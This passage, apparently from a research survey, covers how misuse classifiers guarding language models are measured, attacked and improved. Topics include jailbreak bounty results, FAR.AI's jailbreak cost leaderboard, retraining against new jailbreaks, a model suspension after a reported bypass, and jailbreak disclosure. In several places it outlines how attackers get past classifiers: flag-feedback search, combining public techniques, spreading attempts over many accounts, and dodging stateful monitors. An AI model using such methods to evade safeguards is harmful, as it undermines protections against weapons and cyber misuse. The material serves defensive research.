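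That drop means the probe ranked 22 times as many pairs in the wrong order, 8.8 percent instead of 0.4 percent. Across four models, the AUC fell by 8 to 16.5 points. On individual datasets, accuracy fell by about 1 to 25 points.

The probes could classify prompts by recognizing their source, because six of the datasets contained only malicious prompts and five contained only harmless ones. Anything that revealed the source of a prompt, such as the layout of an email, also revealed whether it was malicious. A separate classifier trained to identify the source dataset was right 96.6 percent of the time.

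To find the shortcuts, Fomin broke the activations down into more interpretable features and compared each feature's weight before and after removing each dataset:

retention = lowest value, over all datasets *i*, of [ weight without dataset *i* / weight with all datasets ]

Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 in the full classifier and 0.2 after Fomin removes one collection of emails. Its retention is 0.1, so nearly all of its apparent value came from that collection. Between 28 and 44 percent of the most important features were shortcuts of this kind, depending on the model. Standard remedies, such as reweighting training examples, did not close the gap.

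The size of the drop is less certain than its direction. Fomin pooled scores from many separately trained probes, whose scales may not match, and this alone can lower the AUC. But pooling does not affect the drops on individual datasets, which were also large on datasets that mixed harmless and malicious prompts. Nobody in the experiment was trying to evade the probes, so an adaptive attacker would probably degrade their performance more than the stricter test did.

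Some specialised filters rely on a different shortcut. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, a 2025 study from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, distinguished whether a request is harmful from whether it has the wording of a jailbreak, two questions that many tests combine. The researchers wrote 990 plainly worded prompts, split equally between harmful, borderline and harmless, and made more than 5,000 disguised versions.

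Two of the filters, LLM Guard and Prompt Guard, caught none of the plainly worded harmful requests in some categories, including hacking and weapons of mass destruction. Some filters flagged a request for a hot chocolate recipe when it used the wording of a known jailbreak. The table shows how a filter that reacts only to such wording would behave.

| Prompt | Correct decision | Decision of a filter that reacts only to jailbreak wording |
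|---|---|---|
| Harmless, plain wording | Pass | Pass |
| Harmless, jailbreak wording | Pass | Flag |
| Harmful, plain wording | Flag | Pass |
| Harmful, jailbreak wording | Flag | Flag |

This filter would get a perfect score on a test containing only plain harmless prompts and disguised harmful ones, even though it ignores what the user is asking for.

Some of the filters were designed to detect jailbreaks, not harmful subjects, which partly explains the result. But LLM Guard, which did well against some elaborate jailbreaks, caught none of the prompts in simple standard encodings. General-purpose language models did better than the filters when the researchers simply asked them whether a prompt was harmful. The researchers ran the tests in January and February 2025, so the ranking of products is out of date. The tests also left out Anthropic's classifiers, which outsiders could not test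 separately.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered a question it had labelled harmful or refused one it had labelled harmless on about 30 percent of prompts. Testing how well a model recognises misuse therefore does not show how well the whole system prevents it.

### Counting what paid attackers find

Anthropic tests its complete system by paying people to break it. Its main measure is

discovery rate = 1,000 × serious vulnerabilities / attack queries

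A serious vulnerability is still an attack that gets sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about weapons. Attackers use the guarded model through its developer interface, and the maximum reward has ranged from $25,000 to $35,000. In later rounds, Anthropic replaced four of the questions, gave attackers sample questions with the grading checklists, and shifted the rewards towards attacks that got answers to more of the questions. Anthropic counts queries only from people who had more than 5 percent of their queries refused, so that people using the access for ordinary work do not inflate the total.

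The table gives results for four systems. The last column, calculated from the published counts, shows the range of underlying rates that would fit each result at 95 percent confidence if discoveries happened at random.

| System | Serious vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Rate per thousand | Range that fits the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
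| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Cascade of two separate classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Final system, with linear probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

The measured rate falls from the oldest system to the newest, but all four ranges overlap. If the newest system had been as easy to break as the oldest, attackers would still have found at most one vulnerability about 15 percent of the time. The improvement is probably real, since there were also design reasons to expect each later system to be stronger than the oldest, but its size is very uncertain.

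Queries also vary in how much effort they take. Anthropic estimated from its logs that people spent 1,736 hours attacking the final system, an average of 114 queries an hour. One attacker might send 10,000 automated variations of one idea, while a more careful one might find the same weakness in 50 queries. The discovery rate therefore depends partly on how the attackers work, and it can fall without any change in the defence.

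Hours of testing are similarly hard to interpret. Attackers spent 1,736 hours in total and found one serious vulnerability, but the successful attack took only 30 hours. The total is a better guide to what a typical participant can achieve, while the 30 hours better indicate what a good attacker can do.

The results also depend on who takes part. Nobody in the paid programme found a jailbreak that got answers to all eight questions past the cascade of two classifiers, but outside experts found universal jailbreaks for it. The paid attackers failed because of their methods as well as the cascade's strength. Cunningham and colleagues thank the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and FAR.AI for attacking various versions of the system, but do not report any comparable expert success against the final version.

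Low discovery rates among paid attackers also did not rule out a successful automated attack. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, described earlier, got past Anthropic's classifier nearly every time.

### The cost of finding a jailbreak

Discovery rates from different companies' programmes are hard to compare because the attackers, questions and rewards differ. Developers can be compared by a cost in dollars if the same outsiders measure it with the same attacks. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes how FAR.AI calculated its figures.

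The researchers collected 67 jailbreak techniques, most adapted from public sources such as papers and forums. The techniques combine into more than 100 million possible attacks. FAR.AI tested 1,000 random combinations and another 500 that one experienced attacker put together. The tests covered 360 harmful requests in five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber.

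Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so the test had three stages:

1. Each attack faced 8 requests per area and advanced in an area if it succeeded on at least half.
2. The survivors faced 24 other requests per area, again needing at least half.
3. The remaining attacks faced all 72 requests in the area and counted as universal jailbreaks if they succeeded on at least 75 percent.

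The headline cost per jailbreak is the amount spent attacking a model with random combinations, divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. For Grok 4.5, the cost was $58 for each of 63 jailbreaks, which implies a total of about $3,650.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Cost per jailbreak, random search |
|---|---|---|---|
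| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |

The division does not work when there are no jailbreaks, so the researchers used a statistical lower bound. If a share *p* of random attacks worked, the chance that *n* attacks would all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 percent gives

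p ≈ 3 / n

If 1,000 attacks all fail, one can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 such attacks work. An attacker would need to try more than 300 on average, which FAR.AI estimates would cost at least $14,200. The real cost could be far higher, and there might be no working attack of this kind at all. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol have the same lower bound, so the test cannot show which is stronger.

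The dollar figures also depend on assumptions about how the attacker works. Timm and colleagues made a second estimate for an attacker who needs just one reliable jailbreak, screens attacks on a few requests, and then pays to confirm the promising ones. This estimate also allows for jailbreaks that are near-copies of one another. For cyberattacks, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* puts the cost of breaking Grok 4.5 at $24, while the second estimate is $206, or $954 without the quick screening. The models ranked in the same order under every setting the researchers tried, so the comparison between models is more reliable than any single price.

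### Why the leaderboard sets a floor

FAR.AI calls the leaderboard a floor because it tests only a minimum level of protection. Its attacks were static. Some include a second message, but the researchers wrote it in advance and did not adjust it to the model's answer. They excluded methods that search for a weakness by repeatedly querying the live system, such as Boundary Point Jailbreaking, because these would have cost too much to run at this scale. They note that such methods can be particularly effective against the strongest systems. The omission therefore matters most for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the two models that passed.

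The expert's results also show how much random search can understate the danger. For Grok 4.5, 77 percent of the expert's attacks were universal in at least one area, compared with 6.3 percent of the random ones. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46 and 1.8 percent. The expert mostly exploited weaknesses that random search had already found and did not tailor the attacks to any particular model.

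The automated graders missed about 24 percent of the successful jailbreaks in a sample that people had checked, which makes the models look somewhat harder to break than they are. But the cost estimate covers only the use of the models, and an attacker without FAR.AI's toolkit would also have to build one or do the work by hand. The test also does not measure whether the answers were correct, so an attacker might pay for a jailbreak and still get bad advice.

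If a model fails, its developer has left it open to techniques that are mostly public and that competitors already block. A model that passes has resisted those techniques but may still be vulnerable to an attacker who studies its particular defences.

### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute has reported how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. According to Davies, who leads this work, they took about 10 minutes to break one model and more than 7 hours to break another released six months later. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a UK government announcement from December 2025, describes this as a roughly 40-fold improvement. It adds that every system the institute had tested could still be bypassed in some way.

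The 40-fold figure reflects more than the difference in strength between the two models' defences. The testers broke the earlier model with a public attack they already knew, so the 10 minutes included almost no time for discovery. If that attack had been secret, the earlier model might have lasted longer and the improvement would have looked smaller. The testers also said they develop more sophisticated methods as defences improve. If they were more skilled when they attacked the later model, 7 hours understates how much harder it had become to break. Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric", and it becomes rougher when attackers use automation, since a program can run overnight unattended.

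The time needed to jailbreak a model also varies with the subject. On one model, the institute's testers needed about 5 hours to get help with biological misuse, but only about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Davies attributes the difference to the effort companies put into protecting a few subjects. In a public competition that the institute helped run, more capable models were only slightly harder to break, and capability accounted for about 10 percent of the variation in resistance. A developer therefore cannot use a model's general test scores in place of an attack on its safeguards.

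FAR.AI found a similar imbalance when it compared two versions of Grok. Expert attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In each of the other four areas, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more. Someone who tested only biology would have concluded that Grok had become much safer.

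## Distribution shift, retraining and patching

A classifier's weights stay fixed after training, but the files, emails or prompts it reads keep changing. This change, called distribution shift, makes the training data out of date. Malware researchers have measured how quickly this shift weakens a detector and how much retraining helps. Other researchers have since applied the same methods to jailbreaks. In June 2026, Anthropic had to patch a released model while the US government kept it off the market.

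### How a detector ages

Attackers cause part of the shift by writing new kinds of malware and altering old ones. Harmless software also changes as developers update their apps to use new operating-system functions, and a detector trained on few examples of those functions may misclassify the apps.

Misuse classifiers probably have two further sources of shift, judging from how they work. A linear probe reads the activations of one particular model, so the developer has to train a new probe for each new model. The definition of harm can also change. Anthropic wants Fable 5's classifiers to block searches for software vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot find, and to allow searches for easier ones. As those models improve, some requests should change from blocked to allowed, and a classifier with last year's labels becomes too strict even if attackers change nothing.

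### Testing in date order

For years, many researchers missed how malware detectors age because they shuffled old and new apps together before dividing them into training and test sets. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) measured the effect in *TESSERACT* with 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10 percent of them malware. They tested Drebin and another well-known detector, MaMaDroid, on four splits of the same apps. The scores are F1, on a scale from 0 to 1.

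| Split of the apps | Drebin | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| All three years shuffled together | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Training on newer apps, testing on older ones | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Malware and harmless apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Training on 2014, testing on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

Only the last split resembles real use. Malware comes in families of closely related programs, and shuffling puts a few members of nearly every family into the training set. A detector on somebody's phone faces families that did not exist when it was trained. The third split also inflates scores, because if the harmless apps are newer than the malware, a detector can learn to recognise recent operating-system functions while learning little about malware.

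Pendlebury and colleagues also proposed a single score for how well a detector lasts, the area under time:

AUT = [1 / (N − 1)] × Σ [ f(k) + f(k + 1) ] / 2, summed over k = 1, …, N − 1

Here f(k) is the detector's score in month *k*, and N is the number of months. A detector that scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 in three successive months has an AUT of 0.7. Over 24 months, Drebin had an AUT of 0.58, and a neural network with the same features had 0.64. The two had scored about the same in the shuffled test. Drebin did better for the first few months and the neural network did better after that, so the right choice depends on how often the developer can retrain.

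*TESSERACT* (2024), an extended version of the study, found that detectors may still perform inconsistently over time even after retraining.

### Labelling a few new apps each month

Continuous learning means updating a classifier regularly with new examples. Labeling them is expensive because antivirus companies can receive hundreds of thousands of new files a day, and analysts can examine only a few of them. In active learning, the detector selects the files for analysts to examine, usually those it classifies with the least confidence.

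Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023), in *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*, found that the F1 score of a detector trained on one year of apps fell from 0.99 to 0.76 within six months. They then simulated monthly updates on apps from 2012 to 2018, with analysts labelling 200 apps a month. A detector that was never updated missed 38 percent of malware on average, the best earlier form of active learning missed 14 percent, and their own method missed 9 percent. Their method also lowered the false positive rate from 0.86 to 0.48 percent.

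The gain came from a better way of measuring the detector's uncertainty. Most apps are harmless, so a detector tends to classify unfamiliar apps as harmless too. In one test, an ordinary similarity-based detector placed about half of a new malware family among or near the harmless apps. Chen and colleagues trained theirs to keep all malware families close together and far from harmless apps, then had it send analysts the apps that fitted their predicted label worst. These included the family causing the most misses, and the detector recovered quickly once it had the analysts' labels.

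### Ten months of jailbreaks

Piet, Huang and colleagues (2025) applied this approach to language models in *JailbreaksOverTime*. David Wagner worked on both studies. The group collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts, all dated, from February to December 2023.

The harmless prompts came from WildChat. About 900 of the jailbreaks came mainly from forums and prompt-sharing sites, and the researchers checked them by hand. They partly simulated the other 3,000, using jailbreaks from JailbreakChat, a website where people posted jailbreaks and voted on them. The site did not record how often people used each one, so the researchers drew ten a day, favouring those with the most votes or the fastest-growing vote totals. They then added a different harmful question to almost every jailbreak.

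A detector trained on the first month and then frozen missed 0.2 percent of jailbreaks at the start and 5.5 percent nine months later. To keep it current, the researchers used self-labelling:

1. They trained a small language model as a detector on the first month of prompts, with labels that people had checked.
2. The detector classified the next week's prompts.
3. The researchers added those prompts to the training data and treated the detector's decisions as correct.
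4. They retrained the detector and repeated the process every week.

The method cut the average miss rate from about 4 percent to 0.3 percent, at a false positive rate of 0.1 percent. Retraining with correct labels for every prompt, which would be far too expensive in practice, did no better. The table shows that the method depends on a good starting point and frequent updates.

| Starting data and retraining schedule | False positive rate | Misses, frozen detector | Misses, own labels | Misses, correct labels |
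|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month of data, weekly | 0.1% | 4.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| One week of data, weekly | 0.3% | 4.5% | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| One week of data, monthly | 0.3% | 4.5% | 4.4% | 0.2% |
| One week of data, every two months | 0.3% | 4.5% | 4.5% | 0.4% |

Retraining on the half of each week's prompts that the detector was most uncertain about left it slightly worse than the frozen detector, presumably because its own labels are least reliable for those prompts. Choosing the most uncertain prompts works well when analysts supply the labels.

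### Where self-labelling fails

Self-labelling goes wrong when the detector misses a new attack. Suppose 100 prompts with a new kind of jailbreak arrive in one week and the detector catches 10. The other 90 enter the training data as harmless, and the next version learns to let them through. Chen and colleagues mention an earlier Android detector, DroidEvolver, that labelled its own training data and quickly poisoned itself this way.

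Piet and colleagues avoided this because the jailbreaks in their data changed slowly, though real jailbreaks may change faster. The 3,000 simulated jailbreaks came from only 76 different texts, so each text appeared about 39 times on average, with a new question attached. A detector that recognised a text once would usually recognise it again.

People wrote the jailbreaks to get past the refusal training of 2023 chatbots, before the detector existed. The researchers state their assumption that attackers are not trying to evade the detector, and they left out attacks that take several messages. Someone who knew about the detector could change methods much faster, or deliberately feed it misleading examples.

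When the researchers tried two automated attacks absent from their data, the self-labelled detector caught only 10 percent of the prompts that drew harmful answers in one attack and 14 percent in the other. They therefore built a second system, active monitoring, that does not rely on what a jailbreak looks like. When a model gives a harmful answer, the system separates the jailbreak from the question and tries the jailbreak with ten other harmful questions. If the answers cover at least five kinds of harm, the system reports a universal jailbreak. Active monitoring caught 51 and 79 percent of the same prompts, respectively.

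Active monitoring detects a universal jailbreak by its ability to unlock many different answers, which the jailbreak cannot lose and still be universal. In the terms of the PDF malware research, this ability is a conserved feature. The system acts only after the model has answered, and its false positive rate was 1 percent, so the researchers suggest using it to alert analysts. The analysts can then label the new attack and add it to the detector's training data.

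### Learning from one example

Jailbreakers have publicly broken some strong defences within hours of release. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) therefore asked how well a developer could block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing one example of it.

Researchers took six published kinds of jailbreak and gave the defender one successful example of each. A language model wrote 1,000 imitations of each kind, using the same approach but different harmful requests. The researchers used these imitations, along with harmless prompts, to update the defence in five ways. Further training of the input classifier worked best. It cut the success rate more than 240-fold for the same kinds of attack and more than 15-fold for variants the defender had not seen. An attack that had worked 60 percent of the time would work about 0.25 percent of the time if the attacker kept using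 it, and up to 4 percent of the time if the attacker changed it in the ways the researchers tested.

In another method, a language model wrote text-matching rules, which are similar to old antivirus signatures. The rules worked well on the original attacks but much less well on the variants, as the history of malware detection would suggest. Generating more imitations of the attacks greatly improved the trained classifier.

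Refusals of harmless prompts rose only slightly, but the researchers suspect this was partly because the classifier had extra training on WildChat, the same collection they used to measure refusals. The test was also static, since the variants came from a fixed list. The method assumes that somebody notices a successful jailbreak, and an attacker who uses one sparingly may never supply the one example the method needs. Even a fast response comes too late if a single answer does the damage, so rapid response suits misuse that takes many requests.

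### An automated attacker in the training loop

A developer can also produce new attacks instead of waiting for them. Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DARWIN*, built an automated attacker that collects jailbreak strategies, combines them and keeps those that work. It attacks an input classifier, the researchers retrain the classifier on the results, and the attacker starts again on the new version. The training loss adds two parts:

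loss = CE( f(x̃), y ) + λ × CE( f(x), y )

Here *x* is the original prompt, *x̃* is the disguised version and *y* is the true label. CE is the same kind of penalty for wrong predictions as in the probe's training. The second part, with λ set to 1, stops the classifier from getting worse at undisguised prompts.

The attacker also disguises harmless prompts, which teaches the classifier that an odd format is not evidence of harm. The finished classifier allowed 80 percent of a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. It allowed 59 percent when trained without the disguised harmless prompts, and 25 percent when trained without any harmless prompts.

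The loop itself made a moderate difference. The classifier caught an average of 95.0 percent of harmful prompts across nine public test sets, compared with 89.6 percent for one trained on a fixed collection of the final attacker's prompts. For types of attack that the researchers kept out of training, the attacker's success rate fell from 54 percent early in the process to 26 percent at the end.

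Letting through a quarter of unfamiliar attacks is still a high failure rate for a classifier that guards against weapons. Newer attackers also beat older classifiers easily, and one later version got past an early classifier 84 percent of the time. Retraining against new attacks has no natural stopping point, and the gains depend on how closely the automated attacker resembles the people who will attack the real system. Qi and colleagues built both the attacker and the classifier, so an outside attacker would be a harder test.

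### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It had at first considered models this strong too dangerous to release because they were so good at finding software vulnerabilities, but Fortune reported that the company now trusted its new safeguards to keep attackers from using those skills.

Researchers at Amazon soon found a way around the safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The US government learned of their report and on 12 June imposed export controls on Fable 5 and on Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States and took effect at once. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

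On 26 June the government let a group of US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with the new classifier described earlier. The classifier blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time but flags routine coding more often.

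Anthropic argues that the jailbreak revealed little, because less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models that Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. In Anthropic's view, the technique had only reached into the safety margin.

If other models could already do the work, the patch did little to keep dangerous help from attackers. Requests that the new classifier blocks go to Opus 4.8, which is one of those models. Meanwhile, coders get more false alarms. The patch may still have been worth making, since it got the model back to its users and answered the government's concern.

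This account comes from Anthropic, which had a great deal at stake in the dispute. Its tests show that weaker models could match what Fable 5 did in Amazon's report, but they cannot show what the same technique would have gotten Fable 5 to do on harder targets, where weaker models fail. Anthropic says researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

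The 99 percent figure also applies only to the technique as reported. In experiments by Peng and colleagues, new variants of an attack kept far more of their success than the original attack did. Anthropic has not published a figure for variants.

### Grading how serious a jailbreak is

Part of the trouble in June was the lack of an agreed way to rate the jailbreak's severity. Software security has had one for about twenty years, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which grades flaws from 0 to 10. Its base score depends on factors such as whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network, whether the attacker needs an account first, and how much damage a successful attack does. These are properties of the flaw, so the base score seldom changes.

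After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale scores a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker could do as much with existing tools | The output matches expert work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
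| Ease of weaponisation | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding the technique takes months of specialist work | The technique is already public |

The scores add up to a level from CJS-0 (for information only) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is rated CJS-0. Otherwise the total sets a minimum level, which reviewers can raise if, for example, no fix is likely soon or the jailbreak becomes more dangerous in combination with others.

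A jailbreak's severity level can fall over time even if the jailbreak doesn't change, unlike the base score of a software flaw. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak that made a model discover Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software, would have been serious in December 2021, when the flaw became public. The same jailbreak would get CJS-0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

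Based on Anthropic's tests, Amazon's jailbreak would probably also get CJS-0, although this is an inference from the draft. The US government had treated the same finding as grounds for an export ban. The rating and the ban could both be reasonable if the government doubted that the demonstration showed the worst the technique could do. The scale grades a jailbreak by what it has been shown to unlock, and a first report may show only part of what it can unlock.

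### Reporting a jailbreak

A researcher who finds a software flaw can usually report it to the vendor or to a coordinating body. The CERT Coordination Center in the United States has taken such reports since 1988. It contacts every affected vendor, helps arrange fixes and publishes an advisory. Researchers traditionally agree to wait a few months before publishing.

In August 2026, Rich Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave complained in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that jailbreaks have no comparable system. Gleave runs FAR.AI, and Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Both report jailbreaks, so they have first-hand experience and would benefit from better terms.

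| | Software flaws | Jailbreaks, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Where to report | The vendor or a national coordinator | OpenAI and Anthropic, for some subjects; most other developers exclude jailbreaks |
| Who judges severity | A public scoring system that anyone can apply | The developer, often by an unpublished standard |
| Secrecy | Traditionally an embargo of a few months | In the weapons programmes, no set end |
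| Flaws that affect several companies | The coordinator tells all of them | Secrecy agreements may prevent the researcher from telling the others |

The programmes that pay for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear jailbreaks are the hardest for researchers to work with. A researcher must be accepted and sign a secrecy agreement, and Anthropic's agreement covers even problems the company has already fixed. Some secrecy is necessary, because a published jailbreak can help attackers until the developer blocks it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this, but they want researchers to be free to describe their work in general terms after a fix and to tell governments and other affected developers.

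Anthropic's cyber programme for Fable 5, which it opened after the suspension, comes closer to what they want. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without a secrecy agreement, report it to other companies, and publish it once they have agreed a date with Anthropic. However, the programme pays nothing and covers only cyber jailbreaks.

Elsewhere, a report may get no real response. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that the model had given detailed guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. The two also worry that companies have an incentive not to record dangers, because the records could strengthen later lawsuits against them, and an incentive to give low severity grades to jailbreaks they assess themselves.

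One proposal is an independent clearing house modelled on the CERT Coordination Center. FLARE-AI, a reporting tool that university researchers released in July 2026, is a small start. It sends reports of AI vulnerabilities into the centre's existing process, but developers do not have to take part.

### Why software flaws are easier to fix

A clearing house would speed up reports, but it could not make jailbreaks as easy to fix as software flaws. Many software flaws are specific mistakes in code. For example, a program may fail to check the length of an input, which an attacker can exploit in many ways. Adding the check stops all of these attacks because they depend on the same omission. Engineers can also run the program's existing tests to make sure that the fix does not disrupt ordinary use.

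A jailbreak rarely has a single cause of this kind. The classifier has learned a boundary between allowed and blocked text, and the jailbreak lies on the wrong side of it. Retraining moves the boundary in that area, but the new boundary may still miss the next variant. It may also block harmless requests, as happened when a patch against Amazon's technique interrupted ordinary debugging. Finding vulnerabilities is also dual use, so the developer has no complete specification of where the boundary should be.

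Retraining a misuse classifier is more like updating antivirus software than patching a vulnerability. An antivirus update helps the detector recognize one more threat but repairs nothing on the user's computer, and malware authors respond with another threat. Software patches can also be incomplete. The first fix for Log4Shell left a gap that required a second fix.

Developers of hosted models have one clear advantage over software vendors, because a new classifier on their servers protects every conversation as soon as it goes live. A software patch protects only the people who install it, and many take months or never do. Piet and colleagues add that retraining a separate classifier is much quicker than retraining the language model, so developers can update the defence without waiting for the next model.

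Google has declined to run a disclosure programme for jailbreaks, arguing that fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. In the experiments, one example was enough to stop nearly all repeats of an attack, which supports their view that a fix can be quick. Variants got through more often, and wholly new attacks more often still, which gives some support to Google's view that a complete fix takes longer. That is not a reason to refuse reports, because a developer can't start on a quick partial fix until somebody reports what to block.

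## Limiting what attackers can query and who gets access

A developer who cannot make a classifier hard enough to fool can still limit how much attackers practise against it and who can use the model. Mail providers and antivirus companies made much of their progress by checking who had sent a message or published a program. Developers who host their language models have similar options.

### What attackers learn from each attempt

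An attacker who submits two versions of an item and sees the classifier block one and pass the other learns a little about where the boundary lies. Each answer gives at most one bit of information, but in principle 20 yes-or-no answers can pick out one possibility among about a million (2²⁰). Real attackers are much less efficient, but Boundary Point Jailbreaking showed that an attack can succeed by learning only whether the classifier flagged each attempt. The attack triggers a great many flags before it succeeds, and the paper concluded that developers need to monitor attempts in batches as well as individually.

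Malware authors have it easier because they can install an antivirus product on their own computer, disconnect it from the internet and test as many versions of a file as they like without the vendor finding out. Some paid Scan4You, an illegal service, to check their files against dozens of antivirus engines and keep the results from the vendors. In 2018, a US court sentenced one of its operators to 14 years in prison. Cloud lookups in modern antivirus products help defenders somewhat, because a disconnected copy cannot use them.

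The developer of a hosted language model sees every attempt and the account behind it. A simple calculation gives an idea of what this is worth. Suppose each attempt has a chance *p* of getting past the classifier, and the developer closes an account after *m* blocked attempts. Then

chance that one account succeeds = 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ

The table uses invented figures, with *p* at 1 in 1,000 and new accounts at $20 each.

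| Blocked attempts before the account closes | Chance that one account succeeds | Accounts needed on average | Cost of accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.0% | 50 | $1,000 |
| 5 | 0.5% | 200 | $4,000 |
| 1 | 0.1% | 1,000 | $20,000 |

Someone with a private copy would need the same 1,000 attempts but no accounts. The calculation treats attempts as independent, which makes the defense look stronger than it is, because an attacker learns from the closed accounts. The strictest limit is also impractical, because nearly all flags are false positives when misuse is rare.

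A well-funded attacker can buy accounts in bulk. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that three Chinese AI companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, an average of fewer than 700 per account. The companies wanted training data, but someone searching for a jailbreak could also spread their attempts across many accounts.

Developers can also reveal less in each response. The STACK paper recommends uniform refusals, which hide which safeguard fired, and Anthropic does not tell users when Claude's self-assessment flags a conversation. Withholding this information conflicts with openness. Claude Fable 5 users, for example, now get a notice when a weaker model takes over, and an attacker can learn from it that the classifier fired.

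### Looking for suspicious sequences

Most classifiers are stateless, meaning they judge each item without considering earlier ones. A stateful defence keeps a history of queries and looks for signs that somebody is searching for a way past the classifier.

The early versions protected image classifiers and assumed that an attacker's queries resemble one another, because each is a small change to the last. One of them measured how far a new query lay from its nearest neighbours in the same account's history:

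average distance = (1/k) × Σ ‖ φ(q) − φ(qᵢ) ‖, summed over the *k* nearest earlier queries

Here φ converts a query into a list of numbers. If the average fell below a threshold, the defence closed the account. An attacker could get around this by using several accounts. A later system, Blacklight, compared queries across all users, but attackers got past it by making their queries dissimilar.

Rashid and Such (2023), in *MalProtect*, adapted the idea to malware. A malware author tends to borrow features from harmless programs, so successive versions of a file need not lie close together in the way that altered images do. MalProtect therefore uses several indicators:

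1. It adds each new query to a history that covers all users, and drops the oldest queries when the history is full.
2. Several indicators examine the history. They measure, for example, how far apart the queries are, which features they share, and how badly a model trained to reconstruct normal queries fails on them.
3. Each indicator gives a score between 0 and 1 for the likelihood of an attack.
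4. A decision model, which has learned how much weight each score deserves, predicts whether an attack is under way. If so, MalProtect takes defensive action. Otherwise the malware classifier answers as usual.

The researchers assumed attackers who could submit thousands of queries from many accounts and internet addresses. MalProtect reduced these attackers' evasion rate by more than 80 percent on Android and Windows malware and did much better than the earlier stateful defences. The researchers report that even an attacker who knew exactly how MalProtect worked could not achieve significant evasion, but they designed that attack themselves, and outsiders might do better.

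Stateful defences have generally done badly against outside attackers. Later in 2023, Ryan Feng and colleagues attacked several, most of them guarding image classifiers, using the defences' rejections as feedback. This raised attack success rates from almost 0 to almost 100 percent. They did not attack MalProtect, so their work does not refute its result.

The method would also need changing for language models. Ordinary business software sends thousands of nearly identical prompts, each with a different customer's name or document in it, so similarity alone is poor evidence of an attack. Traffic volume is also a problem. If a service handles 10 million exchanges a day and an attacker spreads 1,000 attempts over a month, only one exchange in 300,000 is part of the attack. A history covering all users would have to hold a month of traffic to include every attempt.

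Repeated flags from linked accounts are probably a better signal, and developers have moved in this direction. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes safeguards for GPT-6 Astra that use context from a user's other conversations, with longer context for users the company considers high risk. OpenAI has not published how much misuse this catches.

### Identity and reputation in email and software

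Email originally let anyone put any address in the "From" line. Three standards now limit this:

- **SPF** lets the owner of a domain, such as a bank's web address, publish a list of the servers that may send its mail.
- **DKIM** adds a cryptographic signature, which the receiving server checks against a key that the domain publishes.
- **DMARC** requires at least one of these checks to match the domain in the visible "From" line, and lets the owner ask receivers to reject mail that fails.

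Authentication stops a spammer from impersonating a bank's domain, but it does not prove that a sender is honest, since a spammer can register a new domain and sign everything correctly. It also lets a provider keep a record for each domain, roughly the share of its past mail that recipients wanted, as Bradley Taylor described for Gmail in 2006. A domain with a bad record loses access to inboxes, and a new domain has no good record to help it, so a spammer cannot solve either problem by rewording a message.

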